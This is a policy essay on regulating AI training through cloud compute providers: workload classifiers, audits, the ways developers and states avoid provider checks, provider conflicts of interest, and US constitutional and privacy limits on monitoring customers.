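How often the classifier checks a workload also matters. If it checked a harmless workload every 30 seconds and was wrong 3 percent of the time, it would raise about 86 false alarms a day on that workload alone. A practical monitor would have to wait for repeated signs before raising an alarm. Kimpson's monitor did so only when three out of five consecutive recordings looked suspicious.

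With only 50 large workloads, a provider could ask the customers what they were doing. Heim and colleagues propose that it collect a declaration from each, use the classifier to check it, and follow up when the result is doubtful. The classifier would then test a specific claim, such as a customer's statement that it was using 30,000 chips only for inference. If the classifier raised an alarm, the provider would question the customer before considering cutting off the service.

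### What stays invisible, and what customers could prove

A provider could use a perfect classifier to detect that a customer was training a large model, but not to learn whether the model was meant to design medicines or toxins, what data the developer had used, or whether anyone had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Biden's 2023 order, for example, had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A provider could not have checked whether a customer's model fell into that category without looking at the data.

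*Confidential computing* might let customers prove such facts without revealing everything else. It uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data secret even from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100 has one. A customer and a regulator could agree on a test program, which the customer would run on its model inside this environment. The processor would produce a digitally signed statement identifying the program and its result. The regulator could check the signature and learn whether the model had passed without seeing the model's weights.

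The method could also show which data a developer had used in a training run, but the tools are less advanced. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques for commercial use, and that one proposed way to verify training data still required the developer to share sensitive information with the verifier.

Attackers have also repeatedly broken trusted execution environments. Monfared and colleagues cite successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's versions, and cheap, practical ones on Nvidia's. Nvidia says its system isn't designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. This weakness is much more serious when a developer owns the machines and has an interest in a false result than when a customer rents machines in somebody else's building and can't physically reach them.

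A signed statement also proves only what happened inside the protected environment. A developer could prove that one model had passed a safety test and still run a different, untested model on other machines. To prove that it had never used a particular dataset, it would have to account for all its training.

Monfared and colleagues explored a method that doesn't depend on trusted hardware. They sent a chip mathematical puzzles and timed its answers, which came back late if the chip was busy with something else. The method can detect that a supposedly idle chip is working but can't identify the task, and solving the puzzles uses a good deal of power.

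### Auditing the compute supplied to each customer

Providers could do a lot with compute accounting alone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes twice-yearly usage reports as part of *compute provisioning audits*, in which auditors check how much compute a cloud company has supplied to each customer. To prepare a report, the company would combine its billing records with its logs of which chips it had assigned to each customer, and check that each customer's total was consistent with the chip-hours billed. If it couldn't measure utilisation, it would use a standard assumption.

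The paper rates the audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive. It suggests limiting them to heavy users in places with a high risk of forbidden uses. The government would also have to create a system for accrediting auditors.

The November rule's threshold depends on how much computing power a customer has at one time, so auditors could check it with only the assignment logs and the speed of each chip, without estimating utilisation. The logs wouldn't show whether the recommender exemption applied, so auditors would still have to rely on the customer's declaration or on a classifier tested on recommender systems.

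A dishonest operator could also leave a customer out of its records. An auditor could look for this by comparing the records with the number of chips on the site. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s, or 600,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, but its records account for only 450,000. At 34 percent utilisation, the missing 150,000 chip-days would be enough for about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3. If the operator said the chips had been idle, the auditor could check its power records, because a busy chip draws much more electricity than an idle one.

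## Must dangerous AI still pass through large compute providers?

An audit of a cloud company covers only the work that its own customers do on its chips. To avoid such audits, a developer could buy its own cluster, rent abroad, find a way to use less computing, or spread a training run over many small sites. Providers are a bottleneck only if these routes are closed, slow or expensive, which depends on the kind of AI being built or used.

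### Who owns the chips and who uses them

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). (A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.) Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of this computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. Meta has no cloud division, so the other four, which sell compute to outsiders, owned around 60 percent.

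All five companies are American. Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers put the US share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75 percent, with China a distant second, according to The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the leading chips, excluding smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's share at about an eighth of the world total, counting smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

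Newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave have grown quickly, but ownership is no less concentrated, because the hyperscalers' share has risen. That could change, since the figures predate Anthropic's large 2026 contracts with Nscale and Volta. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents chips from newer clouds and rents them to its own customers. Those customers deal with a hyperscaler even though a smaller company owns the machines.

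Even when a few companies own most of the chips, many can remain elsewhere. At the utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume, a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 38,000 H100s, or 0.2 percent of the world's stock. The 29 percent that the five hyperscalers don't own comes to 5.8 million, enough for about 150 such runs at once. Most of those chips are busy, and many are in clusters too small for such a run. But a customer refused by every hyperscaler would need only one of the other owners to agree.

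The largest training runs today probably take around 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size would need 380,000 H100s for 90 days, and very few companies have that many to spare. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range | Where it gets them |
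|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents nearly all, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly from its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents nearly all, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly from its parent company, with some rented |
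| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Owns most of it |

The leading developers use 6.1 million chips, less than a third of all those sold. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that rent, account for 48 percent of that 6.1 million. Outside providers could therefore check on about half of the leading developers' computing. Most of the rest belongs to the developers themselves or their parent companies.

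### Owning the machines

The half that providers can check may shrink, because OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning more of the computing power they use. Epoch AI says that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026. By contrast, SpaceX now rents out capacity to Google as well as Anthropic.

Buying the chips would be expensive for a newcomer. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) prices an H100 at $25,000 and roughly doubles that to cover the server and network around it. At that price, the hardware for a cluster of 38,000 would cost about $1.9 billion, whereas Heim and Egan put the cost of renting compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run at $350 million or more. The owner would still have the chips afterwards, so the difference narrows with each further run. Few besides large corporations and governments can afford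 to buy such a cluster.

The owner of such a cluster would avoid customer checks but would still need almost 50 megawatts of electricity and tens of thousands of chips. The chips would appear in the sellers' delivery records.

Those records are unreliable when buyers lie. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end would fill seven clusters of 38,000, although smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale diversion. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

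### Renting in another country

Chinese developers are the best test of this route, because for four years the US restricted which chips they could buy but largely let them rent. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that Chinese AI companies would have computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100s by the end of the year. They would rent about 24 percent of that abroad and get another 22 percent from smuggled chips (정 2026, *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). About three quarters of the rented chips were in South-East Asia (大G看科技 2026, *英伟达叫停东南亚四国发货*). By that estimate, nearly half of the companies' computing power would come from renting, which the sales controls left open, or from smuggling, which they failed to stop.

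Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, seems to have tried several ways to get Nvidia chips. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In early November, it was reportedly looking for chips at smaller European cloud companies (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). Days later, Bloomberg reported that it had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China, citing documents that Moonshot disputes (Stan, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, 2026). Thirty-two standard servers hold 256 chips, far too few to train a leading model.

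All of these routes still depend on American chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The US can therefore regulate customers who go abroad by attaching conditions to the chips, as its November rule does. A law that only required American cloud companies to check their customers would not have this reach.

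### Needing less compute

Rahman assumes the same threefold yearly gain from better algorithms as Scher and colleagues, a 2024 estimate that may be out of date, and adds that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing each year. Together these reduce the cost of a given capability by a yearly factor of

3 × 1.37 ≈ 4.1.

A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $24 million next year and $6 million the year after. A capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would slip below a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ in

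log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

This helps a developer that is content to be behind. It doesn't help one that hopes to catch up with the leaders by running a small cluster for a very long time. If a run lasts too long, a rival that starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money will overtake it. Rahman takes a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I).

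The three terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms of their yearly multiples. With multiples of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, this gives

1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.375 years,

or four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed all three, as MIRI wants, Rahman puts the limit at about two years. A ban on progress would therefore give a secret developer more time as well.

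*Distillation* also saves compute. A developer trains its model on the answers of another company's more capable model, which gives it some of the benefit of that company's training. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models for this purpose. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

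The cloud company that rents chips to the copier can't easily see the distillation, because the requests go to the developer of the stronger model. That developer controls access to the model and can make distillation harder. The Chinese company Z.AI is behind schedule with its next large model, GLM-5.5, partly because American developers have got better at blocking distillation, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Distillation still requires chips, and the same source expected the new US limits on renting them to delay GLM-5.5 into 2027.

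The cheapest route is to download a model rather than train one. In the first months of 2026, open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A model with 750 billion weights, the size of Z.AI's GLM-5.4, fills 750 gigabytes if each weight takes 8 bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them could hold it. Even at the late-November rental price of the newer and faster B300, $7.19 an hour, ten chips would cost about $72 an hour. The November rule's threshold is 76 times as high, and MIRI's proposed register would also leave out a cluster of ten H100s.

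### Spreading the training over many sites

Chips in a modern data centre exchange results over connections that carry 400 gigabits a second or more. *Decentralised training* joins computers in different places over much slower connections, sometimes the ordinary internet. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it on a share of the data for a number of steps. The sites then exchange their changes to the model, average them, and continue training from the result.

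They also compress the changes before sending them. For a model with 72.7 billion weights at 32 bits each, a full set of changes would take about six and a half hours to send at 100 megabits a second. Compressing it by a factor of 146 cuts that to less than three minutes. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model of that size, achieved this compression with almost no loss of quality, and their chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing.

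Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways of training AI that policymakers often confuse. In the first, one company links several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In the second, many people contribute machines over the internet and nobody is in overall charge.

Rahman summarises a 2025 analysis by Sevilla and Troynikov of Epoch AI, who found it technically feasible to train one model across 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts, about five times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. The large providers are the companies most likely to own 23 such sites, so this isn't a way around them. Splitting training across sites would mainly weaken a rule that counted each building separately.

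Training runs conducted over the internet are still much smaller than today's largest runs. The largest published one, Covenant-72B, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is half of MIRI's proposed limit, a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP, and perhaps a two-thousandth of today's largest runs. The model matched Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Funding is also limited. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the main start-ups in the field had raised $145 million by mid-2025, less than half the cost of renting chips for a single 10²⁶ FLOP run.

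A rich developer determined to avoid oversight could go further. Rahman estimates that hardware outside MIRI's proposed register would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

The last step multiplies the compute by ten but the cost by more than 120, mainly because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them wastes more work as their number grows. Rahman calculates that the 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model only about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre.

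These estimates extrapolate a long way. Rahman fitted the main efficiency losses to experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, and calls the uncertainty above 10²⁶ FLOP substantial. Some assumptions also favour the evader, such as an unlimited supply of good training data. Still, the lower figures are a serious problem for MIRI's treaty, because thousands of companies could afford to spend $1.6 million. The estimates matter less for a customer check at 10²⁶ FLOP, because somebody with $3.8 billion to spend on hardware could more easily build one ordinary cluster and try to hide its purpose.

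Rahman thinks governments could largely restore oversight by combining chip registers with whistleblower rewards, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Decentralised training uses computing power less efficiently, so an evader needs more chips in total, which gives governments more chances to notice missing chips if their register covers most of them. Using more sites also means more people know about the project. Rahman would register clusters with a lot of memory, even slow ones, because a site's memory limits the size of the model it can train.

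Shutting down a decentralised system could be harder than finding it. If the computers coordinate among themselves, a government has no operator to contact, and the network can keep running after losing some of its machines. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, although several start-ups were aiming to build one.

### Why split use calls for shared records

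The same methods help a customer who rents from ordinary cloud companies but wants none of them to see the whole job. Marlow, the imaginary company, could already stay below every provider's warning level by moving its model from one provider to the next. With decentralised training, it could use them all at once, renting 4,000 H100s for 120 days from each of six providers and training a copy of its model at each. Together they would supply the full 10²⁶ FLOP, though slow links between sites would waste some of it.

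Monitoring the rate of computing doesn't reveal a training run split across providers, because an order for 4,000 chips is unremarkable. Workload classifiers don't solve the problem either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that they become less accurate when a customer spreads training across providers, and that each provider's records cover only its own customers. Kryś and colleagues think the volume and destination addresses of data leaving a cluster might reveal a split run, but they expect this to be difficult unless providers share information.

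The useful records are fairly simple. They show who ultimately owns the customer, how many chips it has, and on which dates. Somebody then has to add up the chips across providers. If the six providers reported to a regulator every month, the regulator would see after 30 days that Marlow had 24,000 chips, with three quarters of the run still to go.

Resale makes the total harder to calculate. If Microsoft rents 4,000 chips from a newer cloud company and then rents them to Marlow, both suppliers will have billing records for the same chips. Unless the records name the final customer, the regulator might count the chips twice or trace them no further than Microsoft. And if three of Marlow's six providers were in countries that didn't take part, the regulator would see only half the run, which would be enough for a warning but not for a refusal.

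### More computing after training

Even a complete record of training would miss much of the computing that AI developers do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Yet the legal thresholds mainly measure the final run. *Beyond Training* found that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in Biden's revoked executive order imposed no duties related to inference.

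A model's lifetime inference compute is usually within a factor of ten of its training compute, according to Rahman, so thresholds based on training compute can leave out at least half of the computing a model uses. They also miss developers who train a smaller model and let it reason for longer.

The growth of inference doesn't make large providers less important, though. Someone who trains a model in secret may want to run thousands of copies of it or sell it to the public, and both require many chips for as long as they continue. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it released Kimi K3 because it was short of computing power, according to 大G看科技.

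A safety rule could cover inference by counting the chips a customer has at one time, as the November rule does, but like that rule, it would also cover ordinary chatbot companies.

### What happens when developers lose access

In the week before the November rule was published, several Chinese companies were trying to secure Nvidia chips abroad because they expected tighter restrictions, three people told Reuters (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026)). They would have had little reason to do this if it were easy to get around the large suppliers.

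Moonshot then dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Suppliers also pulled back, apparently further than the rule required. Nvidia reportedly told server makers to stop all shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. 정 reports that an Emirati company that had supplied computing to Alibaba cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect.

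Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with its plans told Reuters, in a story published in The Business Times, that the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

The sources were anonymous, and this is a forecast of a complete loss that hasn't happened. A company in Moonshot's position might also exaggerate the harm to get the rule changed. The cancelled contracts are better evidence, because companies don't normally give up chips they could easily replace.

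The Institute for Progress's figures make the forecast plausible. Chinese companies would lose only about a quarter of their current computing if they lost every rented chip. But before the rule, the institute expected their total to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later. Growth in rented chips, from 1 million to 2.8 million, would have supplied 43 percent of that increase. The rule therefore threatens future models more than existing ones. A company that rents most of its chips would also lose a much larger share of its computing than the average suggests.

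Some observers expect Chinese models to fall further behind American ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the gap could reach nine months. Access to compute therefore still limits Chinese companies, even with help from distillation, smuggling and better algorithms. Losing that access slows them down by months but isn't expected to stop them.

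### Leading models, older capabilities and open models

Large-scale compute is still a bottleneck for leading models. Matching today's largest training runs would require around 380,000 H100s, which would cost about $19 billion to buy and install. A developer couldn't make up for a small cluster by training for years, and the largest published training run over the internet was about 2,000 times too small. The only practical way to avoid outside providers is to own the cluster, and three of the five leading developers already do so or belong to a company that does. Governments would have to regulate those developers directly or act through the companies that sell them chips.

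Matching the leaders a year later is easier. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the same capability would take about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 127,000 H100s running for 90 days. Renting them would cost roughly $1.2 billion at Heim and Egan's 2023 prices. That is still far more than most organisations can pay, but a customer who can pay it has more ways to get around a refusal, including using newer clouds or foreign data centres and splitting orders among several suppliers. Customer checks could delay such a customer if providers in the main countries pooled their records. After about two years, the run would need so little compute that a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer cover it.

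Anyone who wants a capability that was new a year ago can usually download a model that has it, since open models have been only about four months behind the frontier. Compute controls can lengthen that delay by slowing the companies that publish open models, several of which are Chinese and depend on rented chips. But these controls can't withdraw a model that has already been released.

Misuse of an open model doesn't have to pass through a large provider, because ten chips are enough to run a very capable one, and a criminal could rent them almost anywhere or buy them. Data centres full of American chips already run Chinese models for customers around the world (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). A cloud company could look for abuse when it offers an open model as a ready-made service, but not when it rents out bare machines.

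Compute providers still matter when misuse requires a lot of compute. Running 1,000 separate copies of the 750-billion-weight model, to search for security holes in thousands of companies at once, would take about 10,000 H100s. That is 13 times the November threshold, and any provider would want to know who was paying for an order that large.

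## Can compute providers be trusted with this power?

A provider that received an order for 10,000 H100s would check that the customer could pay. It might be less keen to ask what the customer was doing, or to turn down the money if it disliked the answer. It could also misuse a power to refuse customers, for instance by turning away a competitor.

### What a provider loses by refusing a customer

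Anthropic disclosed its ties to its suppliers in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, and in an amended version in November. It has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The contracts run for roughly seven to ten years, and Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. The Amazon commitment equals about 19 percent of all the cloud business that Amazon's customers had signed for at the end of September.

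Amazon and Google are also shareholders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports the stakes they are projected to hold in Anthropic after the share sale, generally without voting rights. Cloud companies also resell Claude to their own customers, and their marketplaces supplied 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would lose Anthropic's rent, its sales of Claude and part of the value of its stake in Anthropic.

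An ordinary fine might not outweigh this. If the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day applied to cloud companies, a provider that ignored a shutdown order for a whole year would pay $7.3 billion, while Amazon's contract with Anthropic brings in an average of $11 billion a year. (Much of that revenue goes on electricity and chips, so the fine could still exceed the profit.)

Other conflicts of interest could make a provider too harsh. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* points out that the hyperscalers sell access to their own AI models while also supplying and investing in companies that compete with them. It adds that the US Federal Trade Commission found that, when chips were scarce, hyperscalers prioritized large companies they had invested in over small start-ups. A provider with a legal duty to investigate customers could use that duty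 as an excuse to delay a rival. It would also learn useful information about the rival, such as when its next big training run would start and finish. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made providers report those dates for foreign customers.

### Shenzhen University's Amazon account

The best-known case of a cloud company supplying chips that the US had tried to keep from China was very small. In March 2024, Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. Reuters found the purchase in Chinese procurement records, and VOA carried the story as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. At about $5 per chip-hour, the rental price implied by Heim and Egan's 2023 estimate, that would rent one server with eight H100s for about a month.

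Amazon broke no law, because US export controls didn't cover renting at the time. The university also wasn't its direct customer. A Chinese intermediary called Yunda Technology had arranged the account, so checking the account holder's name might have revealed only Yunda. The Reuters journalists read more than 50 tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon, and all four went through intermediaries.

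After Reuters asked for comment, Amazon added notes to dozens of its Chinese-language posts saying that some services weren't available in China. It also removed several promotional posts, including one about a Chinese games company that used Claude. Anthropic said it didn't allow customers in China to use Claude, though foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could in some places. Amazon's sales staff had apparently been advertising a use of Claude that Anthropic prohibited.

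Still, the case doesn't show that providers would overlook a customer training a frontier model. Shenzhen University's account was thousands of times too small to trigger the checks that Egan and Heim proposed. In another, much larger tender, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought 500 servers with eight A100s each. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so the order totaled about 20 million TPP, well above the 12 million in the November 2026 rule. A Chinese company won the contract, and Reuters couldn't find out whose cloud it used. Two months after the tender, the US put the university on the Entity List.

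### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft has shown that a cloud company will sometimes cut off a powerful customer. In May 2025, responding to concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. It said it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

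On August 6 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and on September 25 it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith told employees that the investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and emails, and had never opened the files of Israel's defense ministry. The records of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services supported parts of the Guardian's story. Smith also acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments.

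Microsoft found enough in its business records to act, but only after journalists had told it where to look. Its earlier review had found nothing. A regulator that relied on cloud companies to notice wrongdoing in their own records should expect them to miss a good deal, and would need to pass them tips from police, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

According to the Guardian's report in the Irish Examiner, *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the unit appears to have moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story. Microsoft's refusal came more than a month later. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions about this, CBS News reported. A single competitor willing to host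 the data would have been enough to defeat Microsoft's refusal.

In 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of Microsoft's Israeli office had left after an internal investigation into its work for the ministry. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) reported that Microsoft had looked into whether the office was open with headquarters about what the ministry was doing. The employees who know a customer best often have jobs that depend on keeping that customer, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on a provider's local staff to report suspicions.

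Five rights groups, including the EFF, asked Microsoft in May 2026 to publish its findings. Microsoft has published a short report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in which it promises stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts and a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. The channel could help because it gives headquarters a source of information besides the managers who run the account.

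### Fines, audits, inspectors and separation

Lawmakers could fine providers for serving customers they should have refused. A fine deters a provider only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the profit. Suppose a provider would make $50 million from a doubtful customer, and a regulator would discover one such case in 20. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion. If the regulator discovered half of such cases, anything over $100 million would be enough. Better detection could therefore deter providers more than a tougher penalty, and courts would be more willing to impose the smaller fine.

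Liability can also discourage providers from looking for abuse. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, says that a provider that searches for abuse and finds some may become liable for it, while one that ignores abuse may be liable to the victims. A provider that shuts down an innocent customer also has little legal protection. ITIF says these risks deter some companies, particularly small ones, from searching at all. A law could reduce the problem by fining providers for skipping specified checks, rather than for every harm a customer causes, and by protecting those that refuse a customer in good faith.

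Audits make it harder to keep careless or dishonest records if the regulator chooses the auditor. But an auditor who examined Amazon's records in 2024 might have found only the name of an intermediary, Yunda Technology. The records would have to identify the final customer, and somebody would have to check that the intermediary had told the truth.

Microsoft selected and paid Covington, and decided how much of the findings to publish. An independent inspector appointed by a regulator could decide which customers to examine, question employees in private and compare several cloud companies' records of the same customer. A small team could do this if a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP left only a few dozen customers to check. However, a government official would then see the commercial plans of most leading AI developers.

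The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator prefers *structural separation*, which generally means that a company running essential infrastructure may not also compete with the businesses that depend on it. A separated Google Cloud would have no AI models of its own to favour. Separation would also give Google DeepMind an outside supplier. DeepMind now gets most of its computing from its parent company, so nobody independent can confirm its figures. A separately owned cloud business would bill DeepMind for that computing, which would create an independent record of how much it used.

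A separated cloud company would still want Anthropic's $110 billion. Breaking up several of the world's largest companies would also take years of litigation, and lawmakers could appoint inspectors much sooner.

### What the US Constitution would allow

A provider that monitors its customers for the government could violate their rights. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines such monitoring under two amendments to the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. The First Amendment protects free speech and limits laws that force people or companies to speak. Lu's conclusions depend on what a law would make providers do.

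| Duty on the provider | Customer's Fourth Amendment claim | Provider's First Amendment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Report names, payments and compute used | Probably weak | Probably weak |
| Judge whether a model could help hackers | Stronger if the provider must search the customer's data | Stronger, because the report includes an opinion |
| Build a way to decrypt customers' data | Strong | Probably strong |

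A customer bringing a Fourth Amendment claim would have to show, among other things, that the provider was acting for the government, since companies may search for their own reasons. The closest cases concern images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report such images if they find them, but not to look for them, and several appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily aren't government agents. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal was safe by the same reasoning, because it covered only training runs that a provider already knew about. Providers don't currently inspect training data, so a law requiring them to do so might make them government agents.

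Automated monitoring complicates this. Suppose a provider's software flags a customer's data, and a government official opens the data before any employee has looked at it. Two appeals courts have held that this is a new search, and two others have disagreed. A regulator that used workload classifiers to decide whose data to inspect could face the same dispute.

The customer must also have had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encrypting data to locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Lu replies that an encryption key keeps people out, as a lock does, and that the Supreme Court has since given phone data and location records more protection than older cases implied. Courts do not yet agree on how to treat encrypted data in the cloud.

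People usually lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In a 1979 case, the Supreme Court applied this rule to the phone numbers a person dialled, which the phone company recorded for its own business. Lu thinks the amount of compute a customer bought would count as a similar record, and that encrypted files would keep their protection.

The government might reply that customers agreed to searches by accepting the provider's terms of service. Courts are divided on whether this argument succeeds. Lu thinks it may well fail for the big cloud companies, whose terms leave customers in control of their data and include no notice that the company will monitor content for the police.

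Under the First Amendment, the government can usually make a company disclose uncontroversial commercial facts if doing so isn't too burdensome. The date and size of a training run should qualify. Whether a model could help hackers is partly a matter of opinion, and the provider may have no access to the evidence, so a court could apply a much stricter test.

Lu's argument about decryption is the least certain. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that this was compelled speech, but the FBI got into the phone another way and no court settled the matter. Lu argues that cloud companies' encryption expresses their public commitment to privacy, so forcing them to undermine it would force them to express a view they reject. Other scholars think the First Amendment doesn't protect code that only performs a function. A court could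 also accept Lu's conclusion on the simpler ground that requiring a way into every customer's data is far too broad a remedy for a danger that few customers pose.

### Privacy objections, and the reply from billing records

A reporting requirement can be constitutional and still conflict with an ordinary law. ITIF argues that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids providers to give the government customers' names and other records without an exception such as consent or a subpoena, and that routine reporting doesn't seem to fit any exception. In a joint letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, several industry groups asked the government to clarify a related law. Congress could remove the conflict by adding an exception, but the Commerce Department can't amend a statute.

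ITIF also objected to the checks themselves. Few countries have good electronic identity systems, so staff would have to examine scanned documents in many languages, and hackers would try to steal the scans. Providers couldn't check only foreigners, since anyone could claim to be American. Serious criminals would use stolen identities, shell companies or accounts bought from people who had already passed. Foreign businesses might prefer a cloud company that didn't tell the US government about their AI projects. ITIF wanted the government to drop the plan and improve the sharing of information about attacks.

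Most of these objections are persuasive against the proposal they addressed, which covered foreign customers of every size, but they are much weaker against checks on a few very large customers. A company renting 24,000 chips can produce its registration papers, and a provider can afford to pay someone to read them. BSA, which represents software companies, suggested in 2024 that Commerce limit its AI reports to customers using a very large, defined amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a report would list the customer's owners, its chip-hours and the dates, which are the facts a government can most safely demand, according to Lu's analysis. It would not include the customer's code or data.

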